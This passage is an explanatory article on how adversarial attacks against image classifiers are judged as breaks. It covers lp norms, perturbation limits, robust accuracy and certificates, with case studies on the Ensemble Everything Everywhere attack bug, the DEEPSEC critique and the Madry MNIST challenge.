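# When does an adversarial attack count as a break? Disputes over threat models in machine learning defenses

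## What does breaking an adversarial defense show?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made to cause a machine learning model to answer wrongly. Most research concerns image classifiers, models that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change invisible to a person can switch a picture's label. Researchers have since proposed many defenses, such as new training methods, filters that clean a picture before the model classifies it, and detectors that flag suspicious pictures. Other researchers attack these defenses and usually succeed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined, each from a leading conference.

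An adversarial attack counts as a break when it lowers a defense's accuracy well below the claimed figure. The defense's developers can still object that they never claimed it would withstand what the attacker did. Whether that is a good objection depends on exactly what they claimed.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes (cats, ships, trucks and so on), with 10,000 test images kept out of training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones. The best ordinary model labels 99.5% of the test images correctly. The most robust defended model labels 93.6% correctly when the images are unaltered, and 75.28% when a standard set of attacks may alter each image within a fixed limit.

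### Measuring a change to an image

A computer represents a CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of its 32 by 32 pixels. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1. An attacker adds a second list of 3,072 numbers, one to each value. This second list is called the perturbation and written δ.

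The lp norms are a family of measures of the size of δ. The general formula, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give for any p, raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the sum of the changes, and with p = 2 it is the straight-line distance between the two images. As p grows the largest entry dominates, so l-infinity is simply the largest change to any value. The l0 "norm", which is not strictly a norm, is the number of values changed. The choice matters a good deal, as two ways of altering a CIFAR-10 image show:

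| Measure | Every value moves by 8/255 | One pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 3,072 | 3 |
| l1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| l2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| l-infinity | 0.031 | 1 |

The two changes are practically the same size in l2. The white pixel is about 32 times larger than the other change in l-infinity and about 32 times smaller in l1. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

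Besides choosing a norm to measure changes to an input, defenders need to set a perturbation bound, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. All inputs within distance ε of an original image form the lp ball around it. For l-infinity the ball is a box, because each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values may independently move up or down by as much as ε. The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is l-infinity with ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

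The limit is a substitute for a condition that is harder to define, that the picture still shows the same thing. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) say that *RobustBench*, the public ranking from which Bunzel took the defended models, relies on values of ε small enough to keep the true label the same. Without some limit, the task is impossible. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that at an l-infinity distance of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image solid gray, and then no model can do better than guess.

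### Robust accuracy and the two ways to bound it

With a norm and an ε in hand, the standard measure of a defense's failure is its robust error:

Robust error of f = E [ 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } ]

Here f is the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. The expression inside the brackets equals 1 if any permitted change makes the model answer wrongly and 0 if none does. E is the average over inputs, which researchers estimate on a test set. Robust accuracy is one minus this average, or the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An image the model gets wrong without any alteration also counts as an error, because δ = 0 is a permitted change. Of the 2,472 test images counted as errors for the leading CIFAR-10 model, it misclassifies about 640 in their original form.

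The word "some" makes this hard to check. If each value can change by any of 17 whole-number steps from −8 to +8, the ball around one small photograph contains up to 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits and far too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion.

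So attackers choose a loss, a number that is large when the model answers wrongly, and use its gradient to guide the search. For each of the 3,072 values, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The attackers move the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, bring any value that has left the ball back inside it, and repeat, often hundreds of times. This method is called projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a defense around it called adversarial training, in which the model trains on images that the attack has just altered.

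When the search succeeds, the attacker has an image that anyone can check by measuring its difference from the original, running the model on it and looking at it. If the image passes those checks, it proves that a permitted change to that input fools the model.

A failed search shows much less than a successful one. The ball may contain no adversarial example, or the search may have missed it. Gradients describe only the immediate surroundings of a point, and a defense can make them unreliable without removing any adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several causes, including processing steps that have no usable gradient (such as rounding pixel values), randomness that makes each gradient a poor guide to the next run, and computations so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The paper examines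 nine defenses from one 2018 conference that were claimed to be robust without a proof. Seven relied on such effects, and new attacks defeated six of them completely and the other in part.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss measured under that attack. This gap is never negative, so the measured loss can understate the true worst-case loss but can't overstate it. Errors in ordinary test accuracy can go in either direction and shrink as the test set grows, but testing a weak attack on more images only gives a more precise estimate of how the model performs against that weak attack. The gap can be large. One CIFAR-10 defense that kept 75% accuracy under its original style of evaluation fell below 10% under a stronger attack by Uesato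 and colleagues.

Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that the model's answer stays the same throughout an lp ball around a given input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a simple kind that uses the scores a classifier computes for each class before it picks the highest. Suppose "cat" leads every other class by 3 points, and a change of l-infinity size ε provably moves any such lead by at most 50ε. At ε = 8/255, the lead shrinks by at most 1.6 points, so no attack of that size can change the answer. The proof only covers changes smaller than 0.06, because at that size the lead could shrink by the full 3 points.

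Certificates exist for larger networks too, for instance through randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over random noise. They tend to be conservative, so a model may be robust well past the distance that anyone can prove. A certificate also proves only that the answer stays constant, so a model can be certified on a picture of a cat that it labels a truck. A lower bound on robust accuracy therefore counts only the images on which the model is both certified and correct.

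### What a defense's authors claim

The claim behind a defense is that accuracy stays at or above some value a against every attacker in a set S. Mądry and colleagues use S for the perturbations available to the attacker, but a complete claim must also specify what the attacker knows. A threat model consists of the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Athalye and colleagues give 90% accuracy against l-infinity changes of at most 0.031 (about 8/255) as an example of the kind of claim they would like to see.

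The claim is about every attacker in S, so one attacker in S who drives accuracy below a is enough to refute it. To do that, the attacker must produce enough altered inputs that lie within S and that the model misclassifies.

For CIFAR-10, the last condition can be checked by counting errors. Suppose the leading model's claimed accuracy under attack were 75%. Existing attacks cause 2,472 errors in 10,000 images, so 29 more would falsify the claim, but hardly anyone would call that a break. When Croce and colleagues published their ranking, a second evaluation had already lowered the top entry from 66.58% to 66.56%, a difference of two images, and the model kept its place. Researchers reserve the word "break" for a fall well below the claimed figure. They have no agreed threshold for "well below", but they seldom need one because a successful new attack so often reduces accuracy to nearly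 zero.

Carlini and colleagues observe that a defense proposed without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. An unrestricted attacker could flip bits in the model's memory, or replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

### Where a break is open to dispute

The number of errors is rarely disputed, because anyone who has the model and the altered images can repeat the count. The attacker's aim is rarely disputed either for image classifiers, since any wrong label usually counts as a success. It matters more elsewhere. For example, the maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. The remaining questions are whether the inputs lie in S and whether the model's answers to them are really wrong. Together, these lead to four points of dispute.

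If a defense paper specifies an l-infinity limit of 8/255, readers can check whether an attack stayed within it by subtracting the original image from the altered one. An attack that used 16/255 tested a different claim. If the paper never specified a limit, subtraction can't show whether the change was too large.

Threat models also differ in how they measure the size of a change to an input. Limits set in different norms can each allow changes that the other forbids. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench ranks defenses under an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and, separately, under an l2 limit of 0.5. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 produces an l2 change of 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. An attacker who changes a single value by 0.5 stays within the l2 limit but exceeds the l-infinity limit by a factor of about sixteen.

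The attacker's knowledge is harder to handle, partly because the vocabulary is imprecise. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and the defense. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the no-box attacker, who has neither knowledge nor direct access, at the other end of the scale, with gray-box and black-box attackers in between. Athalye and colleagues complain that authors use these words for slightly different things. They would rather list whether the attacker has the architecture, the parameters, the training data, the random numbers drawn at run time, and permission to query the model.

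Attackers are usually assumed to have white-box access, by analogy with Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The robust-error formula also supports this assumption. For a model without randomness, it has no term for the attacker's knowledge. The error depends on whether a harmful δ exists, and secrecy doesn't change that. Researchers who rely on the attacker's ignorance are therefore claiming that adversarial examples may exist but the assumed attacker will not find them. That can be useful, but high robust accuracy as the formula defines it is a stronger result.

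The last point is whether the correct label stayed the same. The formula compares the model's answer on the altered image with y, the label of the original. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) uses a rival definition that compares the answer with the correct label of the altered image. The two definitions agree as long as no permitted change alters what the picture shows. This assumption sometimes fails at the standard CIFAR-10 limit. After checks by people and GPT-4, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) rejected as invalid 727 of the 2,629 altered images that had fooled a leading model.

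All four points depend on an agreed S, so it matters when the defense's authors fixed it. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "an integral component of the defense itself". If the authors declared it in advance, an attack from outside it doesn't refute their claim, though it may reveal much about the defense's practical value. In the slides for their talk, Athalye and colleagues compare two definitions of an adversarial example. They call the one based on a distance limit incomplete but easy to formalize, and the broader one, any input crafted to fool the network, correct but hard to formalize.

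A threat model is less convincing if it was adjusted after a break. Some threat model will exclude any given list of successful attacks, so surviving those attacks is no evidence for the revised claim. The new boundary needs a justification that would have been good before the attack appeared. If the defenders now want to keep something secret, for example, Carlini and colleagues would ask whether they can easily replace the secret once it leaks, and whether an attacker could work it out by querying the model. A cap on the attacker's computing time is harder to justify, and Athalye and colleagues consider an artificial limit below several thousand steps of search meaningless. The revised defense also needs to be tested against a new adaptive attack, meaning one designed against that particular defense, because blocking the attack that broke the old version is little evidence that it will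 withstand the next one.

If attackers test a defense under a threat model other than its stated one, Athalye and colleagues also ask them to say so and to make clear that the original claim still stands.

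## Does a break count if the attack exceeded the declared limit?

In November 2024 four researchers reported that they had almost completely broken a new defense whose declared limit was an l-infinity change of 8/255. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's two creators, examined their code and found that it altered images by much more than that. The attackers agreed that this was an unintended bug, fixed it and published new figures. Since nobody disputed the limit itself, comparing the two sets of figures shows unusually directly how much of the break depended on exceeding it.

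### The defense and its claims

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) aims for robustness without adversarial training. Its classifier makes four copies of each picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarges them to a common size. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it randomly by up to three pixels, and makes small random changes to its contrast and color. The network takes all four copies together as input. The design was inspired by the human eye, which constantly makes tiny involuntary movements and so never works from a single fixed picture.

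The defense also uses the network's intermediate layers. A deep network processes an image through many layers in sequence, and normally only the last one produces an answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small extra classifier on the output of each layer and found that an attack aimed at the last layer hardly affects most of the others. When an attack causes the network to misclassify a dog as a car, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still label it a dog.

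The defense combines the layers' scores using a rule called CrossMax. With simple averaging, an attacker could outweigh all the other layers by pushing one layer to an extreme score. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score that any layer gives that class. Finally, it takes the median score for each class, or the third highest when combining layers of one network.

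Suppose two layers give a picture scores of 2 and 1 for "cat" and both give 0 for "dog", while an attacker has made a third layer give 0 for "cat" and 50 for "dog". The average scores are 1 for "cat" and 16.7 for "dog", so averaging picks "dog". After the first subtraction, the "cat" scores are 0, 0 and −50 and the "dog" scores are −2, −1 and 0. The second subtraction changes nothing here. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so "cat" wins.

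Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defense with AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks behind the RobustBench ranking, using its version for models that use randomness. At 8/255, their best model without adversarial training, which combined three separately trained networks, kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes. The top RobustBench entries at the time, both adversarially trained, scored 73.71% and 42.67%. With a little adversarial training, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reached about 78% and 51%.

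The 72% came from only 128 test images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 64% to 79%. The CIFAR-100 figure came from only 512 images.

They also found that when they used gradients to alter a picture until their model changed its answer, the alterations often looked to people like the new class, whereas attacks on ordinary models look like noise. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples are interpretable in this way will usually be robust. They thought it very unlikely that their voting rule was masking gradients, in the sense of making them useless to an attacker.

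### The attack and its bug

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once: Ensemble Everything Everywhere Is Not Robust*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) concluded that the defense did mask gradients, through both its randomness and its voting rule. They adapted their attack to these features and reported that robust accuracy fell from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of the paper's four authors, had also worked on the 2020 paper that circumvented thirteen defenses.

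Fort tried to reproduce the result with separate code that tracked the size of every change, and could not get consistent results. The cause was a mistake in how the attack restarted. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each a complete search by projected gradient descent. Within a round, the code correctly kept every value within 8/255 of that round's starting image. But from the second round on, it started from the previous round's altered image instead of the original.

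If x is the original image and xₖ the image after round k, the threat model requires

‖xₖ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255

and the code enforced

‖xₖ − xₖ₋₁‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

The second condition lets the changes add up. After k rounds, an image can differ from the original by up to k × 8/255, if some value moves the full eight steps in the same direction every time. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports growth close to this maximum, with total changes of 8, 15.8, 23.6 and about 30.5 steps out of 255 after rounds one to four. Twenty rounds allow up to 160 steps. One image from the attack code had changed by about 83 steps, and the damage is obvious at a glance.

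This kind of bug is easy to miss. The function that carried out each round was correct, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem. The bug also pushed the results in the direction the attackers expected, since a successful adaptive attack normally produces a steep fall in accuracy.

Jie Zhang, the paper's first author, agreed with Fort's diagnosis by email on December 10, 2024. Two days later Tramèr publicly called the bug "an unfortunate mistake" and apologized. The attackers then issued a corrected version in which they explain the bug, thank Fort and include an evaluation by three other researchers, Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. The attackers also adopted a separate script to check the size of their changes to the inputs. They retitled the paper *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, removing the verdict from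 the title.

### What remained of the break

With the limit enforced, the attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 test images. Both versions of the paper also report the results after each technique the attackers added, and the results before the faulty stage are the same in both.

| Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new attacks | 62% | 48% |
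| Last result before the faulty stage (both versions) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Final result, first version (limit exceeded) | 4% | 1% |
| Final result, corrected version (limit enforced) | 11% | 14% |

The first version claimed accuracy drops of 58 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 47 on CIFAR-100. The attack had already caused 34.5 and 28.5 points of those drops, respectively, before the bug had any effect. Even without the faulty stage's results, the defense lost more than half its accuracy to permitted changes. The claim that the remaining accuracy was close to zero depended on the faulty stage.

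With a sample of only a hundred images, sampling error gives a range of about 6% to 19% for the 11% result and about 8% to 22% for the 14% result. Both ranges are well below the original figures of 62% and 48%.

Fort also objected that the attackers had tested a weak version of the defense, built from a public notebook meant as a quick demonstration. Fort ran an adaptive attack, kept within the declared limit, on a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a larger network, and reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. Fort concluded that the defense keeps "non-trivial" robustness, and that some of the attack's remaining successes should not count because people shown the altered pictures also saw the new class.

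The complaint about the weaker model is fair, since an attack on one model doesn't refute an accuracy figure for another, and the 72% on CIFAR-10 belongs to a combination of three large networks. But Fort's own result hardly supports the published figures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported about 46% on CIFAR-100 for a single network of this type. If "more than 20%" means somewhere in the twenties, Fort's attack removed around half of that. The 72% is not much more reliable. It was measured with a standard suite of attacks, and a tailored attack on a closely related model lowered accuracy by another 50 points.

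The attackers refuted the published claim of state-of-the-art accuracy at 8/255, and they could have done so without the faulty stage. They did not establish the charge of "no robustness", because the only evidence for it was the results of 4% and 1%, which both relied on changes that the threat model forbids.

Fort's opposite conclusion isn't established either. Both 14% and 20% are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and a better search for adversarial examples might lower them. The significance of any remaining accuracy also depends on the dataset. A program that answers "cat" to every picture has 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at any epsilon, because a tenth of the test images are cats and no attack can change its answer. A score of 11% is barely above that baseline. On CIFAR-100, always giving the same answer scores only 1%, so a true robust accuracy of 14% would be a modest achievement,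 though still only a third of what the best adversarially trained model scored at the time.

No later published test appears to have replaced these figures.

### What success at one epsilon implies about another

Fort was right to reject the first version's final numbers, even though the images in question really did fool the model. The reason is a simple fact about lp balls. In a given norm, the ball of radius 8/255 around an image lies entirely inside the ball of radius 16/255. An attacker with the larger allowance can do everything that an attacker with the smaller one can, and more besides. If R(ε) is the robust accuracy at limit ε, then

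R(ε₂) ≤ R(ε₁) whenever ε₁ < ε₂.

A break at a small epsilon is also a break at every larger one, because the larger limit permits the same altered images. If an attack at 8/255 brings accuracy down to 11%, robust accuracy at 16/255 can't exceed 11% either.

A successful attack above the declared limit doesn't show that the defense fails within it. If an attack at 30.5/255 brings accuracy down to 4%, robust accuracy at 8/255 could be 4% or 90%, because every image the attack found may lie outside the smaller limit. The certificate described earlier, for a picture where "cat" leads by 3 points, rules out any successful attack at 8/255 (0.031) but covers only changes smaller than 0.06. The faulty attack passed that size in its second round, when its changes reached 15.8/255 (0.062). An image proven robust at the declared limit could therefore have been counted as a failure of the defense in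 the first version's results.

A certificate proving that the answer stays constant throughout the larger ball also covers the smaller ball, but not vice versa. Attacks carry over in the opposite direction, from the smaller ball to the larger.

The limit applies to each image separately, so an attack that exceeded it on some images can still provide valid evidence from any altered image within 8/255 of its original. Anyone who has the altered images can discard those outside the limit and count again. They can also shrink an oversized change until it fits, provided they then run the model on the result, since the smaller change may no longer fool it. The recount still gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, though probably a loose one, because the search was not restricted to changes within the limit. A new attack that enforces the limit will normally give a tighter bound.

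If epsilon is large enough, an attack's success provides no evidence about any defense. By its sixteenth round, the faulty attack could change each pixel by up to 128/255, which is enough to turn an image solid gray and make it impossible for any model to classify.

### DEEPSEC and limits that are too large on purpose

Five years earlier, Carlini had made a similar complaint about DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defenses that Ling and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. They reimplemented many published methods and ran them against one another. On CIFAR-10 they deliberately used large l-infinity limits of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual 8/255 (0.031), and some of their experiments went up to 0.5 and 0.6.

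In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) objected that limits this large no longer preserve the true label. A limit of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn any image solid gray. At 0.6, the attacker can set each pixel to any level between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever its original value, which is enough contrast to draw a faint copy of a completely different picture. The faulty attack of 2024 could reach 160/255, or about 0.63, slightly more than DEEPSEC's highest setting.

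The DEEPSEC researchers had by then replied in *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* (2019), a public discussion thread that Carlini had opened on their code repository in February. They wrote that the literature had no uniform standard, that related papers used values from 0 to 32 steps, and that an influential 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues had set 0.1 for CIFAR-10. They said they had used the larger values only for comparison, in a simple test of whether the size of a change affects how well detectors spot it.

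The first part of the reply has some merit. Standards were looser in early 2019 than they later became, and the authors pointed out that even Mądry and colleagues, who trained their model for 8 steps, had tested it at up to 30. Carlini answered that testing across a range is good practice because it lets readers see accuracy fall to zero as the limit grows, but that a comparison at a single value needs a representative one. Most of the recent CIFAR-10 papers he listed used 8 steps or fewer. A model trained for 8 steps does badly at 25 or 32 whether or not its authors' claim was true. Carlini asked twice for a justification of 0.6 but got none in the thread.

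One of DEEPSEC's results also conflicts with the inequality for R(ε). Carlini noticed that on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the platform's attacker succeeded less often with a limit of 0.6 than with a limit of 0.2. A competent attacker could not do worse with the larger limit, because any image allowed under 0.2 is also allowed under 0.6. The DEEPSEC team said the experiment used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step whose length equals the limit and can therefore miss smaller changes that would have worked. The table thus recorded how often the attack succeeded when every value changed by 0.6, rather than how often an attacker could succeed with any change up to 0.6.

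Tests above the declared limit are useful for exposing a weak attack, though they can't refute the defense. If accuracy doesn't fall as epsilon (the maximum allowed change to each pixel) grows, or stays high when epsilon is large enough to turn every image gray, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.

DEEPSEC's attacks also had a more basic weakness. Ling and colleagues generated the altered images against an undefended model and then tested every defended model on those same images. An image built to fool one model often fails on another, so the defended models did well, and they called all the defenses "more or less" effective. The oversized limits did not make that conclusion safe. A defense that is robust at 0.1 is also robust at 0.031, but robustness at 0.1 means that no permitted change succeeds, and surviving a few changes designed for another model is much weaker evidence.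 According to Carlini, most of the defenses in the study had 0% robustness against the best attacks then known.

DEEPSEC's code also had errors. DEEPSEC reported that the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at a limit of 0.3, while Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same model. Over sixteen runs, the success rate of DEEPSEC's version had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so many of the differences between methods in its tables could be due to chance. Its summary scores also averaged over attacks with different norms and limits. A defender has to withstand the attacker's best option, so an average that includes weak attacks is a poor measure of security.

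The authors defended their choice of attacker in a second thread, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). Their paper had said near the beginning that it considered an attacker who knows the model but is unaware of any defense. They added that adaptive attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove that a given one is the best. That last point is correct, but it doesn't justify choosing an attack known to be much weaker.

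Carlini was willing to set aside the choice of attacker, but he asked that the abstract, the conclusion and every general statement in the DEEPSEC paper carry the same restriction as the definition near the beginning. For instance, "capability of defending against some adversarial attacks" would be narrowed to transfer-only attacks, which are built on a different model. He asked for this because a speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defenses work against white-box attackers.

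## Does a break count if it uses a different measure of distance?

In June 2017 Aleksander Mądry's group invited other researchers to attack one of its adversarially trained classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) let attackers change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, an l-infinity limit. In October Yash Sharma and Pin-Yu Chen dropped that limit and instead tried to keep the sum of the changes small. Their attack fooled the model on 94.5% of the images they tested.

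Two limits in the same norm are easy to compare, because the larger limit allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Limits in different norms are harder to compare, because each usually allows some perturbations that the other forbids.

### The challenge and the attack

Mądry's group released their training code and the network's architecture but kept the parameters secret until the contest closed in October, so entrants had to build adversarial examples on other models and hope they would also fool the secret one. Each entry was an altered copy of all 10,000 MNIST test images, which have 784 pixels each, with a single gray value per pixel. The most successful entry reduced the model's accuracy to 92.76%.

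Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, called the 0.3 rule "an unrealistic constraint on the attacker". They used the elastic-net attack, which they had developed with other colleagues. It looks for the image x that minimizes

c · f(x) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

where x₀ is the original image and every pixel of x must stay between 0 and 1. The term f(x) is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so it falls as a wrong class pulls ahead. It stops falling once the wrong class leads by κ, a setting called the confidence. A higher κ makes an image more likely to fool other models too, but requires a larger change. The number c sets how much fooling the model matters compared with keeping the change small.

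The other two terms penalize the size of the change. With β = 0, only the squared l2 distance remains, and the attack is the same as Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack. Sharma and Chen got their best results with β = 0.01. At that setting, the l1 term is larger than the squared term for any pixel change smaller than 0.01 and smaller for any larger change, so it mainly discourages tiny changes. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explains that after each step, the algorithm restores any pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value and moves every other changed pixel back by β, which leaves a larger change to fewer pixels.

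Sharma and Chen built each image to fool three undefended models at once, reasoning that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They then tested it on the defended model. At confidence 30, the attack succeeded 94.5% of the time when they used three undefended models and 44.9% when they used only one.

The table gives their results on 1,000 test images when any wrong label counted as a success, with the size of the change averaged over the images where the attack succeeded. The last row gives the largest change the challenge's rules allowed under each measure.

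| Attack | Success | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, confidence 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| Largest change within the rules | | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.30 |

The maximum l1 size of 235.2 is 784 pixels times 0.3. An attacker can reach it on any image, because every pixel has room to move by 0.3 up or down. The elastic-net changes exceeded the per-pixel limit by a factor of three, but their average l1 size was about a seventh of the maximum possible under that limit, and their l2 size about half. Changing 67 of the 784 pixels by half the pixel range would give roughly the same l1 and l2 sizes.

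### What the attack refuted

Sharma and Chen's preprint originally had a title beginning with "Breaking", but within a day they changed the word to "Attacking". The new word describes the result better, because the robustness claim covered changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, while the largest pixel change in their successful images averaged 0.97.

The claim itself has held up unusually well. Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. After releasing the parameters, they opened a second ranking for white-box attacks, in which a standard search with 50 random restarts reduced accuracy to 89.62%. By August 2021, after nearly four years of work by specialists with full access to the model, the best attack had reduced it to 88.00%, only 1.6 percentage points lower than the standard search. That result was still at the top when the ranking closed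 to new entries in 2022.

Sharma and Chen anticipated the objection that a model trained for 0.3 will naturally do badly against larger changes, so they retrained it with higher limits. At 0.3, the retrained model kept 91.14% accuracy under attack. At 0.4 and above, training failed, and accuracy was about 11% even on unaltered images. At most settings it was exactly 11.35%, which is what a model scores on MNIST by answering "1" to every image, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones. Sharma and Chen concluded that the defense cannot be extended past 0.3, but the results show only that their training runs failed. Another defense, described below, still classified half of the test images correctly at 0.44.

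Their criticism of the 0.3 limit is stronger. Mądry's group had chosen l-infinity as a stand-in for changes that leave the digit recognizable. The limit let an attacker add obvious gray noise to the whole picture but not change even one pixel from black to white. Sharma and Chen's images looked much cleaner than ones that projected gradient descent had altered by a similar l-infinity amount. They concluded that l-infinity should not be the only measure of visible change. This is a good argument against the choice of threat model, but it doesn't change the accuracy reported under that threat model.

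The pictures are weaker evidence than the l1 figures suggest, though. Sharma and Chen did not test whether people still read the altered digits correctly, and their changes exceeded the limits that later researchers set for MNIST, which were 10 in l1 and 2 in l2. At confidence 30, the average change in successful images was at least twice each limit. At confidence 10, the averages fell to 19.2 in l1 and 2.6 in l2, still above the limits, and the success rate fell to 39.9%.

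Changing the norm is a fairer test when the defense's evaluation didn't depend on a particular norm. Lu and colleagues used the elastic-net attack on MagNet, which detects suspicious images and repairs the rest before classifying them. Like MagNet's developers, they assumed an attacker who doesn't know the defense is there. They bypassed MagNet with about 90% of their MNIST images and 80% of their CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% and 52% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. However, they had to train their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce its published performance.

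### Comparing limits in different norms

For a change δ to an image with n values, the norms always satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n · ‖δ‖∞

The gaps can be large because n is large. When an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, as in the earlier example, the l2 size of the change is √3,072 (about 55) times its l-infinity size, and the l1 size is 3,072 times its l-infinity size. Changing a single value by 0.5 exceeds the usual l-infinity limit, but the l1 size of that change is only about 1/193 of the l1 size in the first case.

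The table uses the same arithmetic to compare three common limits for images of this size. Each row gives the largest change that one limit permits, by each measure.

| Limit | Largest l1 | Largest l2 | Largest l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| l2 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l1 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |

Each ball in the table permits changes that both of the others forbid, so none contains another. A successful attack under one limit is therefore not automatically a break under another, and a certificate for one doesn't fully cover the others. The balls do overlap, but *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) warns against assuming that the overlap between the l2 and l-infinity balls is enough for training in one norm to provide robustness in the other.

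An l2 change of at most 8/255 is always within the l-infinity limit of 8/255, so an attack that small would refute a claim in either norm. An l-infinity attack at 8/255, however, is certain to refute an l2 claim only if the l2 limit is at least 1.74.

Such bounds are unnecessary for any particular image, because anyone can measure the change to it in the norm that the defense declared, whatever norm the attacker used in the search. An attack designed to minimize l1 refutes an l-infinity claim if it produces enough misclassified images within 8/255 of the originals in l-infinity distance.

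ℓ1 attacks on undefended models can often succeed without changing any single value by much. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three ℓ1 attacks on six ordinary classifiers and added a cap on the change to any single value. With caps of 32/255 or lower, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success. In six of the twelve attack-classifier combinations that used CIFAR images, a cap of 8/255 or less was enough to keep at least 95% of it. Results for adversarially trained models varied more.

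The cap has to apply during the search. Shirian and colleagues found that clipping finished images to the cap reduced attack success by up to 88 percentage points more than searching within the cap from the start. So if someone clipped Sharma and Chen's images to 0.3 and the model then classified them correctly, that would be weak evidence that no attack within the rules exists.

Shirian and colleagues also showed that two changes with the same l1 size can look quite different, depending on whether they are concentrated in a few places or spread out. So the l1 norm is not a reliable measure of visible change either.

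### Why the model failed in other norms

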